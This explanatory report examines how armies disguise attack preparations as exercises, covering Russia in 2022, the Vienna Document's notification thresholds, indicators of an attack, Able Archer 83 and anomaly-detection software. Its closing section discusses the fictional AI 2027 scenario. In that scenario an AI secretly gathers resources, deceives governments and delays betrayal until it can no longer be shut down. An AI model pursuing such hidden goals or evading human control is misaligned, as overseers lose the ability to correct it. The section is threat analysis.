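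Some Russian soldiers knew they were being sent to fight. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *Captured Russian admits*, a platoon commander says that his orders were to take Kharkiv in three days and that troops went to fight, not to train. The agency described this as one of the first such admissions, which suggests that most earlier prisoners had said they were sent to train. Both accounts could be true if commanders told their troops late and unevenly. An officer near Kharkiv might have known his objective while a private in Belarus still believed he was on an exercise. There is no reliable estimate of the share who were deceived.

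RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) drew on operational data from the Ukrainian military. As The Insider reports, it found that Russia had planned to overrun Ukraine in ten days and annex it by August, and that Russian units were not ready because the plan depended on deception. A battalion commander who believes he is on exercise does not study the roads to his objective, ask for more ammunition or prepare his men to come under fire.

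Other mistakes made the damage worse, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the secrecy. Russian forces carried supplies for about four days, and some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Both reflected the belief of Putin and his intelligence chiefs that Ukraine would hardly resist. Better-informed soldiers would still have had too little fuel, although their officers might have noticed the shortage sooner.

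Egypt had also hidden its attack plans from its troops, but they had practised the crossing they were then ordered to make. According to RUSI's study of the Zapad series, even Zapad-2021 rehearsed a mobile defence on friendly ground, in which Russian forces retreat, wear down an advancing enemy and counter-attack. That was poor practice for a long offensive against an enemy defending its own cities.

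Keeping privates and lieutenants ignorant of the plan also could not mislead American intelligence, which Russia most needed to deceive, because the Americans had access to the Russian leadership's plans. The deception may have misled intelligence services that relied more on intercepts from ordinary units, and it probably kept soldiers from telling their families or refusing to go. Massicot criticizes Putin for hiding from his own army a plan that Washington already knew.

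The exercises helped observers judge Russian intentions but misled them about Russian ability. *Defending the Union. Zapad-2021*, published in December 2021 by the Estonian research centre ICDS, concluded that Russia had shown it could keep its front-line troops steadily supplied. Kofman saw a combat-credible force, and American officials thought Kyiv might fall within days. An exercise shows how an army performs against a scripted opponent, on familiar ranges and after two months of preparation.

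### Reading the later exercises

Russian exercises looked different once the war in Ukraine had begun, because the army was known to be fighting there. Moscow claimed that about 50,000 troops took part in Vostok-2022, held in the Far East that September, down from the 300,000 it claimed for Vostok-2018. The British defence ministry thought the true figure for 2022 was no more than 15,000. Observers took the smaller exercise as a sign of how much of the army the war had absorbed.

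Zapad-2025 drew more attention. In February 2025 Zelensky, who had doubted warnings of a Russian invasion in early 2022, told the Munich Security Conference that Russia planned to send troops to Belarus under the pretext of exercises and might use them against Ukraine or a NATO country. Belarus first said it expected about 13,000 participants, then roughly halved the number and moved the main events away from its western border. American officers attended as observers. Putin said 100,000 troops took part across all sites, a figure few outsiders accepted.

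NATO officials saw no sign of an imminent attack. Most of Russia's combat units were fighting in Ukraine, and the exercise brought a much smaller force to Belarus than the one there in February 2022. Neighbouring countries took precautions anyway. About twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace two days before the exercise opened. Poland, which was holding its own exercise with some 30,000 Polish and allied troops, closed its border with Belarus for almost two weeks. The closure blocked the crossing that carries most of the rail freight between China and the European Union.

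## Rules for announcing and observing exercises

Belarus's figure of 12,800 troops for Zapad-2021 is hard to understand without the rules on announcing and observing exercises. Since 1975, European governments, the United States and Canada have promised to tell one another about large exercises in advance. If a government has stated the place, purpose, size and dates of an exercise, its neighbours can check these against what they see.

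### From Helsinki to Vienna

At the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) in Helsinki, thirty-five governments made the first promise to announce military exercises. Under the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), states agreed on a "voluntary basis" to notify each other at least 21 days before any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops, and to give its general purpose, area, approximate dates and strength. A state that arranged a manoeuvre at shorter notice was expected to report it as early as it could before the start. The Soviet Union, whose territory extended beyond Europe, was expected to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Each government chose whether to invite observers and whether to report troop movements outside an exercise.

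The same governments went much further in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), which was politically binding but not a treaty. They doubled the notice period to 42 days and extended the rules to all of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals. They also agreed to exchange calendars of the next year's exercises every November. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was on that calendar, and an exercise of more than 75,000 required over a year's notice.

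In the last three days of the talks, East and West mainly disputed how large an exercise had to be before the duties applied. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO accepted higher thresholds than it wanted, and that its military advisers did not expect this to matter much. Under the agreement, states had to give notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They had to invite observers to exercises with at least 17,000 troops, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported in the first year of the new rules. Czechoslovakia held the first exercise large enough to require observers.

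The Stockholm Document also introduced inspection on demand. A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a particular area, and the other state could not refuse because it disputed the reasons for the request. It had to let in a team of up to four people within 36 hours of the request, and the team could survey the area for up to 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same state.

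These rules would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to use exercises as cover for preparing its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Moscow announced the Neman exercise on 23 July, the day it began. Under a 42-day notice rule, it would have had to announce it by 11 June, three weeks before a meeting at which the Politburo could not decide what to do about Prague. It would also have had to report the divisions moving into Poland, because the Stockholm rules cover large concentrations of troops even when they are not exercising. A government can still plan an exercise as a pretext that far ahead, but it has to do so before it knows whether it will need one.

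The states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and have revised it several times. The current version is the *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the CSCE's successor, which has 57 members. In *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, a chapter of a yearbook from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Anthony explains that the states lowered the thresholds in successive versions because armies were holding fewer and smaller exercises.

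| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify others at | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns and rocket launchers |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Invite observers at | No duty | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns and rocket launchers |
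| Snap exercises | Notify as early as possible | Notify when the troops start; observers only after 72 hours | As in 1986 |
| Inspection on demand | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year in each country |

Chapter III of the Vienna Document also sets out a procedure for asking about unannounced military activity. A state worried by another's "unusual and unscheduled" activity outside normal peacetime locations may demand an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting with the other, which concerned third countries may attend. After that it can call a joint meeting of all participating states, which are supposed to assess the situation and recommend how to calm it.

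### Staying under the threshold

The drafters exempted snap exercises from the 42 days' notice because an army needs to know whether its troops can respond to an order they did not expect. Anthony counts six large Russian snap exercises in 2013, the first of them the largest of its kind in two decades, and five more in 2014. He describes the inspection of February 2014 as a possible "smokescreen" for moving special and airborne forces into Crimea. An attacker can do a lot in the 72 hours before it has to invite observers. Armed men held the Crimean parliament by the morning after Putin ordered the inspection, and Russia would not have had to invite observers before 1 March.

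A government that holds a snap exercise above the threshold must still give notice when it starts and invite observers if it continues. To avoid these duties too, the government has to keep the official troop count low. The Congressional Research Service found that Russia routinely did this by claiming a total below the threshold or by holding several small exercises instead of one large one.

Since Stockholm, the notification threshold has applied to troops taking part in the same exercise "under a single operational command". The drafters had a sensible reason for this condition, since without it a state might have to add up every unit that happened to be training that week. But it also lets a government divide one exercise among several commands and count each separately. The Stockholm rules require a notification to mention related exercises only if those exercises are themselves large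 enough to require notification.

For Zapad-2021, Russia's defence ministry advertised 200,000 troops but said that fewer than 6,400 in Russia would be under a single operational command, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, Belarus Launch Massive Military Drills as NATO Watches* (2021). That was too few to require notification, and NATO received no invitation to observe. Belarus gave a figure of 12,800, which is above the 9,000 at which a state must notify, so it avoided only the duty to invite observers, although the Congressional Research Service describes the figure as a way to avoid reporting.

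The chief of the Russian general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that 20,000 troops took part at the Mulino training area alone on 13 September, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 6,400, since both can be true only if at least four separate commands were exercising there that day. RUSI's analysts had instead seen one military district take control of troops from elsewhere.

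The advertised total of 200,000 troops is also questionable. Spread evenly over the 14 ranges and bases that the ministry listed, it would come to about 14,000 at each, above the Vienna observation threshold of 13,000. The Estonian service lists 290 tanks for the whole exercise, ten fewer than the 300 that require observers. That is one tank for every 690 soldiers, whereas the two thresholds work out to about one for every 43. Either most of the 200,000 took no part in the simulated fighting, which fits the view that Moscow inflated the total, or the army used more tanks than it admitted. Russia invited no observers, who could have settled some of this.

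### The questions of February 2022

Ukraine had used the Chapter III procedure in April 2021, during the spring build-up. At the meeting, European Union governments made recommendations that Russia never followed, according to Ukraine's envoy in Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*.

On 9 February 2022 Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia invoked the procedure over Allied Resolve, the exercise that Russia and Belarus were about to hold near Ukraine. They addressed their questions to Belarus, as the host. Two days later Ukraine sent its own questions to Russia. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* reports that Ukraine asked about the purpose, exact location and end date of the Russian activity, and the units and equipment involved.

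The deadline passed on 13 February without an answer, and Ukraine asked for a meeting within 48 hours (The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022)). Russia replied formally the next day. According to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia had no activity large enough to report, so Chapter III did not apply, and that Russia would not attend the meetings. The Russian delegation in Vienna added that these were scheduled exercises and nothing unusual (TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*).

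The two arguments complement each other. If the troops were on a scheduled exercise, Moscow did not have to explain them as unusual activity, and if the exercise was below the threshold, it did not have to report it as an exercise either. *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document* (Suciu, 2022) quotes Russia's ambassador in Minsk, Boris Gryzlov, as saying that the Vienna Document sets a cap on troops and that "this limit has not been exceeded, so there is nothing to worry about". The figures of 9,000 and 13,000 are actually thresholds that a state may exceed whenever it likes, provided it tells the others and lets them watch.

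Belarus, unlike Russia, took part. The OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), which records a session on 16 February, includes several governments' accounts of Belarus's answers. Belarus maintained that the activity was below the thresholds and did not threaten its neighbours. Lithuania pointed out that a Belarusian general had said on 21 January that almost all the country's armed forces would take part in it, along with Russian units from the Far East. Latvia's delegation found it hard to believe that a government did not know how many foreign troops were on its territory or when they would leave.

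In one answer, Belarus told the Baltic states that some of the Russian units from the Far East were doing tasks outside the scope of Allied Resolve. So by Belarus's own account, the exercise explained the presence of only some of the Russian troops near its borders. Lithuania asked what those tasks were and was still waiting for an explanation on 16 February.

Belarus also invited Lithuania and Latvia to send observers to the last phase of the exercise, from 18 to 20 February. Lithuania welcomed this but said that a voluntary visit could not replace the agreed measures. The observers would have seen a real exercise on three days chosen by the host, and would have been gone when the troops stayed on instead of going home.

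Forty-four states attended the consultations that Ukraine had requested, but Russia stayed away from these and from the joint meeting that followed, as Ukraine's delegation complained to the OSCE. Russia did attend an ordinary session on 17 February. According to the OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022), the Russian delegation listed the dates on which it said an invasion had been forecast since the previous April, ending with 16 February, and sarcastically predicted new ones. At the joint meeting on 18 February, Carpenter (2022), in *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting*, gave the American estimate of 169,000 to 190,000 Russian personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. The build-up had continued while the members went through every stage of the procedure in nine days. They could not force Russia to stop, since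 the OSCE decides by consensus and the Vienna Document has no penalties.

### The agreement since the invasion

The 2011 version of the Vienna Document is still the latest. According to the article *Vienna Document* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a secondary account from March 2026, states stopped making full updates after the fighting in Ukraine began in 2014, and Russia was still objecting to a revision in late 2020. The PIR Center (2022), a Moscow research institute, saw the problem with snap exercises and suggested that Russia could be more open about its unannounced readiness checks and allow full observation of them.

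Belarus still uses the Vienna Document when it is convenient. In February 2025 it notified the other members of a snap readiness exercise, and BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document* (2025) stresses that the notification was voluntary. Its first troop estimate for Zapad-2025 was almost exactly at the threshold for inviting observers. Poland closed its border with Belarus even after Belarus had halved that estimate, so at least one neighbour had stopped relying on declared totals.

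### Does notification help the defender or the attacker?

Anthony describes notification as a way to reduce the risk that a neighbour will mistake a training mobilization for the start of an offensive. Catching disguised attacks was not the negotiators' main aim. Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973, when it took preparations for an attack to be an exercise. An army preparing an attack can also use notification rules to avoid causing alarm.

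Observers can watch a genuine exercise and still miss preparations for an attack. Under the Stockholm rules, the host shows observers around so that they can "confirm that the notified activity is non-threatening in character". Each country may send two observers, who follow the host's instructions and need not be shown restricted sites. If such observers had visited the Suez Canal in the first days of October 1973, they would have seen a genuine exercise and talked to officers who believed it was only an exercise. Few would have noticed that the Egyptian army had left bridging equipment near the bank weeks before, and their report would have strengthened the case for waiting.

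A proper notification must include the coordinates of the exercise area and the dates of every phase, including the one in which troops recover and leave. Neighbours can then check whether troops appear elsewhere or stay longer than their government declared. The 42-day notice requirement is also hard to meet for an attacker who decides late. To comply for the active phase of Allied Resolve, Belarus would have had to send its notification by 30 December 2021, about two weeks before Belarus and Russia seem to have settled the dates.

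A missing notification is a stronger warning of attack if the government usually gives notice of its harmless exercises. Suppose a state gives proper notice of 95 per cent of its harmless exercises, but of only half of those that hide an attack. A missing notification is then ten times as likely before an attack as before a harmless exercise, while proper notice roughly halves the odds of attack. If the state instead evades the rules in 90 per cent of its harmless exercises and always before an attack, a missing notification is only 1.1 times as likely before an attack as before a harmless exercise, and a neighbour learns almost nothing from it.

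Russia had declared implausibly low numbers for years and had ignored the recommendations of April 2021 without invading, so by February 2022 another low number and another refusal were normal Russian behaviour. Nobody has shown that Moscow evaded the rules to make such behaviour seem normal, and ordinary military secrecy would also explain the evasions. They had the same effect on observers as a run of harmless exercises, but each was itself a breach or near-breach that the other members let pass.

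Notification therefore helps most between states that usually comply. Lithuania reported its 2022 exercises with allied forces and was preparing to host two Belarusian officers as observers that March, so an unannounced concentration there would have stood out. Inspection is more useful against a government that habitually evades the rules, because inspectors do not have to rely on the numbers the host declares. But the Stockholm rules accepted that *force majeure*, meaning circumstances beyond a state's control, could prevent an inspection. Russia suspended verification visits in early 2022, blaming COVID-19, and the suspension was due to end four days after the day it invaded Ukraine.

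## How defenders tell preparation from drill, and what it costs them

A government whose neighbour evades the notification rules has to judge the neighbour's intentions from what its army does. The most useful evidence is a step that would be expensive for a peaceful army and dangerous for an attacking army to skip. Few steps fully meet both conditions.

### Steps that training seldom needs

Troops train mostly with blanks and a small allowance of live rounds, so an army that issues live ammunition to whole divisions is probably no longer just training. A government that only wants to frighten its neighbour can truck shells forward and back again, at some expense, but an attacker cannot do without them. Analysts often cannot see the ammunition, and Grabo notes that they often estimate an army's supplies by assuming that the supplies travel with the units. In 1968 American analysts judged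 the Soviet force ready on about 1 August, when most of its divisions were in place, although the supply build-up was still going on. Their concern eased when nothing happened in the next few days, even though the force was becoming more ready.

In 1945, Japanese intelligence officers estimated that a Soviet attack in Manchuria would require at least 100 days of military traffic on the Trans-Siberian Railway. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and rear-service troops, and the officers concluded that the attack could come at any time after 1 August. It came on 8 August, and the Japanese army still lost Manchuria within weeks.

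Grabo thought that medical support might differ more between peace and war than any other kind of supply. An army going into combat needs far more drugs, and different ones, along with surgeons and field hospitals. Heavy buying of malaria drugs may even be a clue to where the troops are going. Copple treats the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border around 19 February 2022 as tactical warning of the invasion. Tents and operating tables are fairly easy to stage, though, and during the pandemic many armies put up field hospitals for civilians. Moving blood is harder to fake, and it correctly indicated an attack in 2022, but that is only one case.

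Calling up reservists takes workers from their jobs, so it is better evidence of attack preparations than threats in the press, which a government can make easily. But short call-ups are also part of ordinary training, and Egypt's long series of them helped to mislead Israel. The length of a call-up is more informative. Grabo suggests that if an army keeps reservists past the legal peacetime limit, say three months, the government may have passed secret wartime decrees. This sign can come too late, as it would have when Egypt attacked nine days after its last call-up began. Observers may also miss a call-up. American intelligence did not notice the reservists who filled out Soviet units in May 1968, and it recognized the July mobilization largely because Moscow announced it.

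Keeping a unit in the field after an exercise disrupts its training and its soldiers' leave, so armies have some reason not to do it without a purpose. Still, judging intent by whether troops go home has misled people in both directions. Ukraine's general staff raised a false alarm that Russian troops had stayed behind after Zapad-2017, while in 1968 the last Soviet troops from the June exercise left Czechoslovakia seventeen days before the invasion. An army can also leave only its equipment behind, as Russia did in spring 2021, which costs less than keeping the troops in the field.

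A government that fears being attacked may also evacuate soldiers' families, so Grabo goes too far in listing this among the signs that can only mean an offensive. Such an evacuation is also easy to stage or omit, and Egypt omitted it in 1973. The Soviet evacuation flights that October were more informative because Moscow was protecting its own people rather than Egypt's cover story.

A lull in training can also be a sign of preparation. In a real alert, commanders stop routine training, call units back to their bases, and do not send missile crews to distant ranges. A report of quiet may therefore mean that the army has stopped practising. In 1968 the Soviet army's supposed exercises wrecked its normal summer training programme, so an analyst could have checked whether the usual exercises were taking place.

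### Why several kinds of evidence are harder to manage

If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of hiding or explaining away each of five steps, and those chances are independent, he succeeds with all five only about a third of the time. The steps also involve different people, so a cover story has to satisfy doctors, railway managers and employers as well as soldiers.

Different kinds of evidence help defenders only if someone sees them together. Copple describes how the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs, kept the fleet silent at sea and had stations on land send false messages before Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Edward Layton, an American naval intelligence officer, assumed that the silent carriers were still in home waters. But Japanese diplomats were also burning their codes, which the radio deception could not explain. Embassy staff often burn codes when they expect to leave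 within days. The US Navy knew about the burning but did not tell the army's intelligence staff in Hawaii.

Separate indicators help less if they all rest on the same assumption. Zeira watched Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war by bombing the enemy's air force. Egypt had decided to skip that step, so even many separate reports from the airfields would have been falsely reassuring.

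### Comparing with an older year

A defender can guard against a drifting baseline by comparing each month with a fixed earlier year. The *cumulative sum*, a test that factories use to detect when a machine is slipping out of adjustment, makes this comparison and adds up small excesses over time.

Suppose that in the chosen year a border training area received an average of 100 military vehicles a month, with a standard deviation (the typical size of random swings) of 20. Each month the analyst subtracts 110 from the count, which allows for a little harmless growth, and adds the result to a running total. He resets the total to zero if it falls below zero and raises an alarm if it reaches 100. In this invented year, the underlying level rises by three vehicles a month.

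| Month | Vehicles | Change on previous month | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 94 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | 113 | +19 | 3 |
| 4 | 106 | −7 | 0 |
| 5 | 121 | +15 | 11 |
| 6 | 109 | −12 | 10 |
| 7 | 128 | +19 | 28 |
| 8 | 115 | −13 | 33 |
| 9 | 131 | +16 | 54 |
| 10 | 134 | +3 | 78 |
| 11 | 120 | −14 | 88 |
| 12 | 139 | +19 | 117 |

No month exceeds the one before it by more than 19 vehicles, less than one standard deviation, so comparing each month with the last detects nothing. A count as high as 139, the highest recorded, would occur by chance about once in three years. The running total passes 100 in the twelfth month because it adds up every excess since the fifth. If activity had stayed at its old level, the test would give a false alarm about once in 930 months.

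An opponent could exploit weaknesses in the test. Activity that settles at 9 per cent above the old average will seldom trigger it. If the neighbour builds an ordinary new barracks, the total will climb until somebody chooses a new baseline year. Choosing one is sometimes right, but it can also make a dangerous level of activity officially normal.

### Acting on what the neighbour could do

A defender can also act on a neighbour's capability rather than its intentions. Copple recalls a meeting at which American military planners argued for more than ninety minutes over how to define unambiguous warning and ended further apart than they began. Copple would have planners rely on ambiguous warning, judged from an adversary's posture and readiness to start a war. Grabo's rule for reading posture is to treat a large build-up of ground forces beyond any reasonable defensive need as probable preparation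 for an attack. Under a rule like that, the boats and bridges at the Suez Canal would have called for a response whatever Zeira thought of Sadat's plans.

Judgements about intent tend to return to intelligence assessments. By March 1950, American army intelligence was correctly reporting that North Korea could attack the South at any time, but it added that it did not expect an attack for the time being. Grabo thinks this largely cancelled the warning.

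Capability is also hard to measure quickly enough to give warning. The analysts who keep lists of enemy units usually want to identify a unit before they add it. In the summer of 1950 there were many reports of troop trains heading north through China, but these analysts did not accept until about 1 October that parts of six Chinese armies were in Manchuria. Grabo says this delayed warning by at least six weeks. In early August 1968 the Soviet Union had eleven or twelve divisions in Poland, where it normally kept two, and even the analysts most inclined to alarm would hardly have believed so high a number. Analysts can also overestimate capability, as American intelligence greatly did with the Soviet missile force in the 1950s. A government that acted on capability would then have prepared against missiles that did not exist.

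The larger problem with responding to capability is that an army is often able to attack when it doesn't intend to. China already has most of what it would need to blockade Taiwan, so a rule of responding to that capability would keep defenders on alert permanently. In most of the earlier examples, mobilizing every time was a greater burden than the risk justified.

### Staying ready

If a neighbour could attack on almost any day, the defender can keep enough troops, aircraft and ammunition ready to limit the damage from a missed warning. Taiwan's immediate combat readiness drills are a modest version of this. A permanent force is much more expensive. Armies commonly assume they need about three brigades to keep one at the front, because another is recovering while the third trains. In the earlier example, surprise caused a loss of 50 units and the chance of an attack was 20 per cent. A standing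 force that halved the loss would be worth at most 5 units over the whole period, the same as the cost of five mobilizations.

Readiness also wears off, as Bomber Command's had by the day the German ships sailed in 1942. Troops who wait for years without being attacked can become habituated as easily as analysts can.

Ready forces near a border also deprive the neighbour of warning. To the neighbour, a defender's forward divisions may look like Syria's in 1973, which could attack from their defensive positions. Minefields, shelters and dispersed airfields largely avoid this problem because they cannot seize territory, but they take up land and only delay an attacker.

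### Able Archer 83

A defender can also mistake a drill for an attack. In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover, and its officials claimed to believe that NATO might do the same.

In the Able Archer exercise, NATO practised reaching a decision to use nuclear weapons, which was an awkward thing to rehearse given Soviet planning. *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance* (Blackwell, 2020), a study of more than 200 American and Soviet nuclear exercises, found that each side watched the other's exercises and misread them. In the Soviet scenarios, Soviet forces almost always struck first, as soon as their intelligence concluded that a NATO decision to use nuclear weapons was imminent.

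Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the head of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, later described what followed. His account appears in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, part of its published series of diplomatic documents. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and hold it at thirty minutes' notice, for a total of at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that its crews were loading a set of weapons they had never loaded before, which would mean their drills had left out this step.

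Perroots told his commander that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise and that there was too little evidence to raise the real American alert level. He did not learn until December that another Soviet air force had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this in November. An alert would have shown Soviet observers real American preparations in the middle of a nuclear exercise.

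The American warning system missed the Soviet alert for a week. Soviet units had secretly stopped flying, but the first two days without flights ran into a weekend, and the following Monday was the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday because the overlap caused "a warning problem that can never be solved".

Officials and historians still dispute how frightened Moscow was. American intelligence agencies concluded in two 1984 estimates that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that talk of one was propaganda. In the first, they argued that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had thought an attack possible. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, judged these conclusions overconfident. It noted that the analysts had not specified what precautions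 they would have expected from a frightened Soviet Union. It also criticized the claim that "each Soviet action has its own military or political purpose sufficient to explain it". Israeli officers explained away the signs from Gaza one at a time in much the same way.

The board relied heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who worked for Western intelligence and escaped to Britain in 1985. He described a KGB programme, begun in 1981, to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, which Soviet leaders thought might come during an exercise. Reports from KGB officers in London reinforced the fear in Moscow.

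The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute that publishes declassified records, obtained the board's report after a twelve-year effort and presented it as proof that the scare was real. The board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It also thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter-attack a strike launched under cover of the exercise, according to another National Security Archive page. The State Department's editors are more cautious. They agree that the Soviet military reacted differently than it had to earlier NATO exercises, but say the reasons are unclear.

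Accounts also differ on how routine the exercise looked. Perroots called it an annual event with a deliberately uncontroversial scenario. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four new elements, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers on 170 flights under radio silence. An observer who compared it with the previous year's exercise had some reason for concern.

The alert and the arming of the aircraft are good evidence that some Soviet officers thought the danger worth guarding against, but weaker evidence that the leadership expected war. In the earlier cost calculation, cheap precautions were worth taking at a risk below 1 per cent, so a commander who thought an attack very unlikely could still have ordered them. By the same reasoning, a limited alert cannot show that the leadership felt safe.

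### Machines that learn what is normal

Since 2025 NATO has been testing software that looks for unusual activity in satellite images. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025), the headquarters that develops new methods for the alliance, asked bidders for a tool that would watch at least 70 sites and 100 airfields and check the whole area for changes at least weekly. Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025) reported that the satellite company Planet announced a NATO contract in June 2025 and described it as a move from watching chosen targets to detecting anomalies over broad areas.

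NATO's SINBAD service monitors garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites and holds more than nine years of historical data, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *SINBAD* (2026). The command's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (2026) describes the service as a pilot rather than a finished tool and gives no figures for how often the software finds real changes or raises false alarms.

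Software that checks 170 places every day and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would produce about 620 false alerts a year. The cumulative-sum test, run monthly on the same places, would produce about two, but would be much slower to detect a sudden build-up.

In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) trained a separate model on orbital data for each of 2,544 Russian objects in space. Each model was an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress records and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual records less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error counts as an anomaly. The best version scored 0.764 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases the model catches. A simpler method scored 0.758. These scores measure agreement with a standard statistical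 test for outliers, so they do not show how well either method detects preparations for war.

The models flagged 0.19 per cent of observations between February and August 2021 and 3.01 per cent in the six months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The researchers read the rise as a sign of preparation, but it may have occurred simply because their training data covered the first period and not the second. Alarms jumped from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, just after the training data ended. In the two years after the invasion the models flagged 27.83 per cent of observations, which could reflect wartime activity, orbits drifting away from the old data, or both. The Zapad-2021 exercise also took place in September 2021, so even a real change might have been part of the exercise. The researchers propose testing the method on exercises next.

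Software of this kind can be conditioned, because it learns to treat whatever is in its training data as normal. The "normal" period in the study included Russia's build-up of spring 2021. If a system's records show a division coming to a border range and leaving again in four autumns, the system will probably treat a fifth arrival as ordinary. *EarthSight* (2025), a proposed system for getting urgent satellite images to the ground faster, gives high priority to a build-up like the one at Yelnya in western Russia, because it departs from the baseline, and low priority to ordinary traffic. Images of an army that had made its build-ups routine might therefore be sent later.

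Engineers can prevent this habituation by freezing the training data, but the alarms may then multiply until somebody retrains the system, raises the threshold or stops reading the alerts, any of which brings habituation back. Software has some advantages over the Israeli leaders of 1973, since it is not affected by embarrassment over the last alert or concern for its reputation. It can also compare this autumn's activity with that of an autumn many years ago. For the Russian border, however, nine years of records reach back only to about 2017, so they include nothing from before Russia first invaded Ukraine in 2014.

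The Soviet alert of 1983 would have been hard to detect with a system trained on the Soviet calendar, because the system would have predicted no flights on the 7 November holiday. It could have caught the alert several days sooner only if its records included regular Soviet flights on the Thursday and Friday before the holiday.

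## Whether an AI-directed buildup could use the same cover

Companies build data centres, factories and robots for ordinary reasons, much as armies hold exercises for ordinary reasons. In an AI-directed buildup, AI systems would do most of the planning for that growth, toward a goal that the people responsible had not approved or did not know about. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but writers on AI have made most of the argument that people could mistake such a buildup for business as usual.

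### The argument

An AI system that meant to escape human control would need physical resources. The most detailed version of this claim is in AI 2027, a fictional scenario that forecasters published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a company deploys Agent-5, a system whose real purpose is to gather power and resources for its predecessor. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works patiently through the company and the government. A system whose computers depend on human engineers and power-station crews would have good reason to wait until machines could replace those workers.

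Gathering those means would take time, and other people could see it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, relied on a similar idea in 2025 when they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, governments would deter each other from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any rival project that came too close to it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that governments would have to watch each other's projects, chiefly by tracking computing power, chips and data centres. MAIM concerns rival governments rather than an AI system acting against its owners, but such a system would need many of the same sites. Diplomats in the scenario AI 2027 think large data centres are "hard to miss".

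People who had watched AI expand for years without disaster might treat further expansion as normal. In the scenario, people remember that earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock-market crashes came to nothing, so they discount newer ones. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems design a shared successor. Like the patient planner in the earlier calculations, it puts off its betrayal for an unusually long time because delay makes it stronger. People trust it more with each week that passes without treachery, although a quiet week would look the same whether or not it was loyal.

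Nobody in the scenario has to disguise the buildup. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is developing terrifying weapons, and China's AI systems make the same case to Beijing about America. Both governments then set up special economic zones where AI acts as the central planner and ordinary regulations do not apply, and investors put in trillions of dollars. This resembles Lukashenko's invitation to Russian troops more than Egypt's canal exercise, because the authorities have approved the visible buildup and are wrong only about its purpose.

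The scenario makes the argument specific enough to check, but it is not evidence that people would behave this way. Its writers say they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one.

### How fast it could grow without standing out

AI 2027 gives several reference points for the speed of such a buildup. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. A car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might double in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks. The scenario assumes that the zones would double about once a year on their own and somewhat faster by trading with the rest of the economy. It largely agrees with a report by the research group Forethought that calls the process an "industrial explosion".

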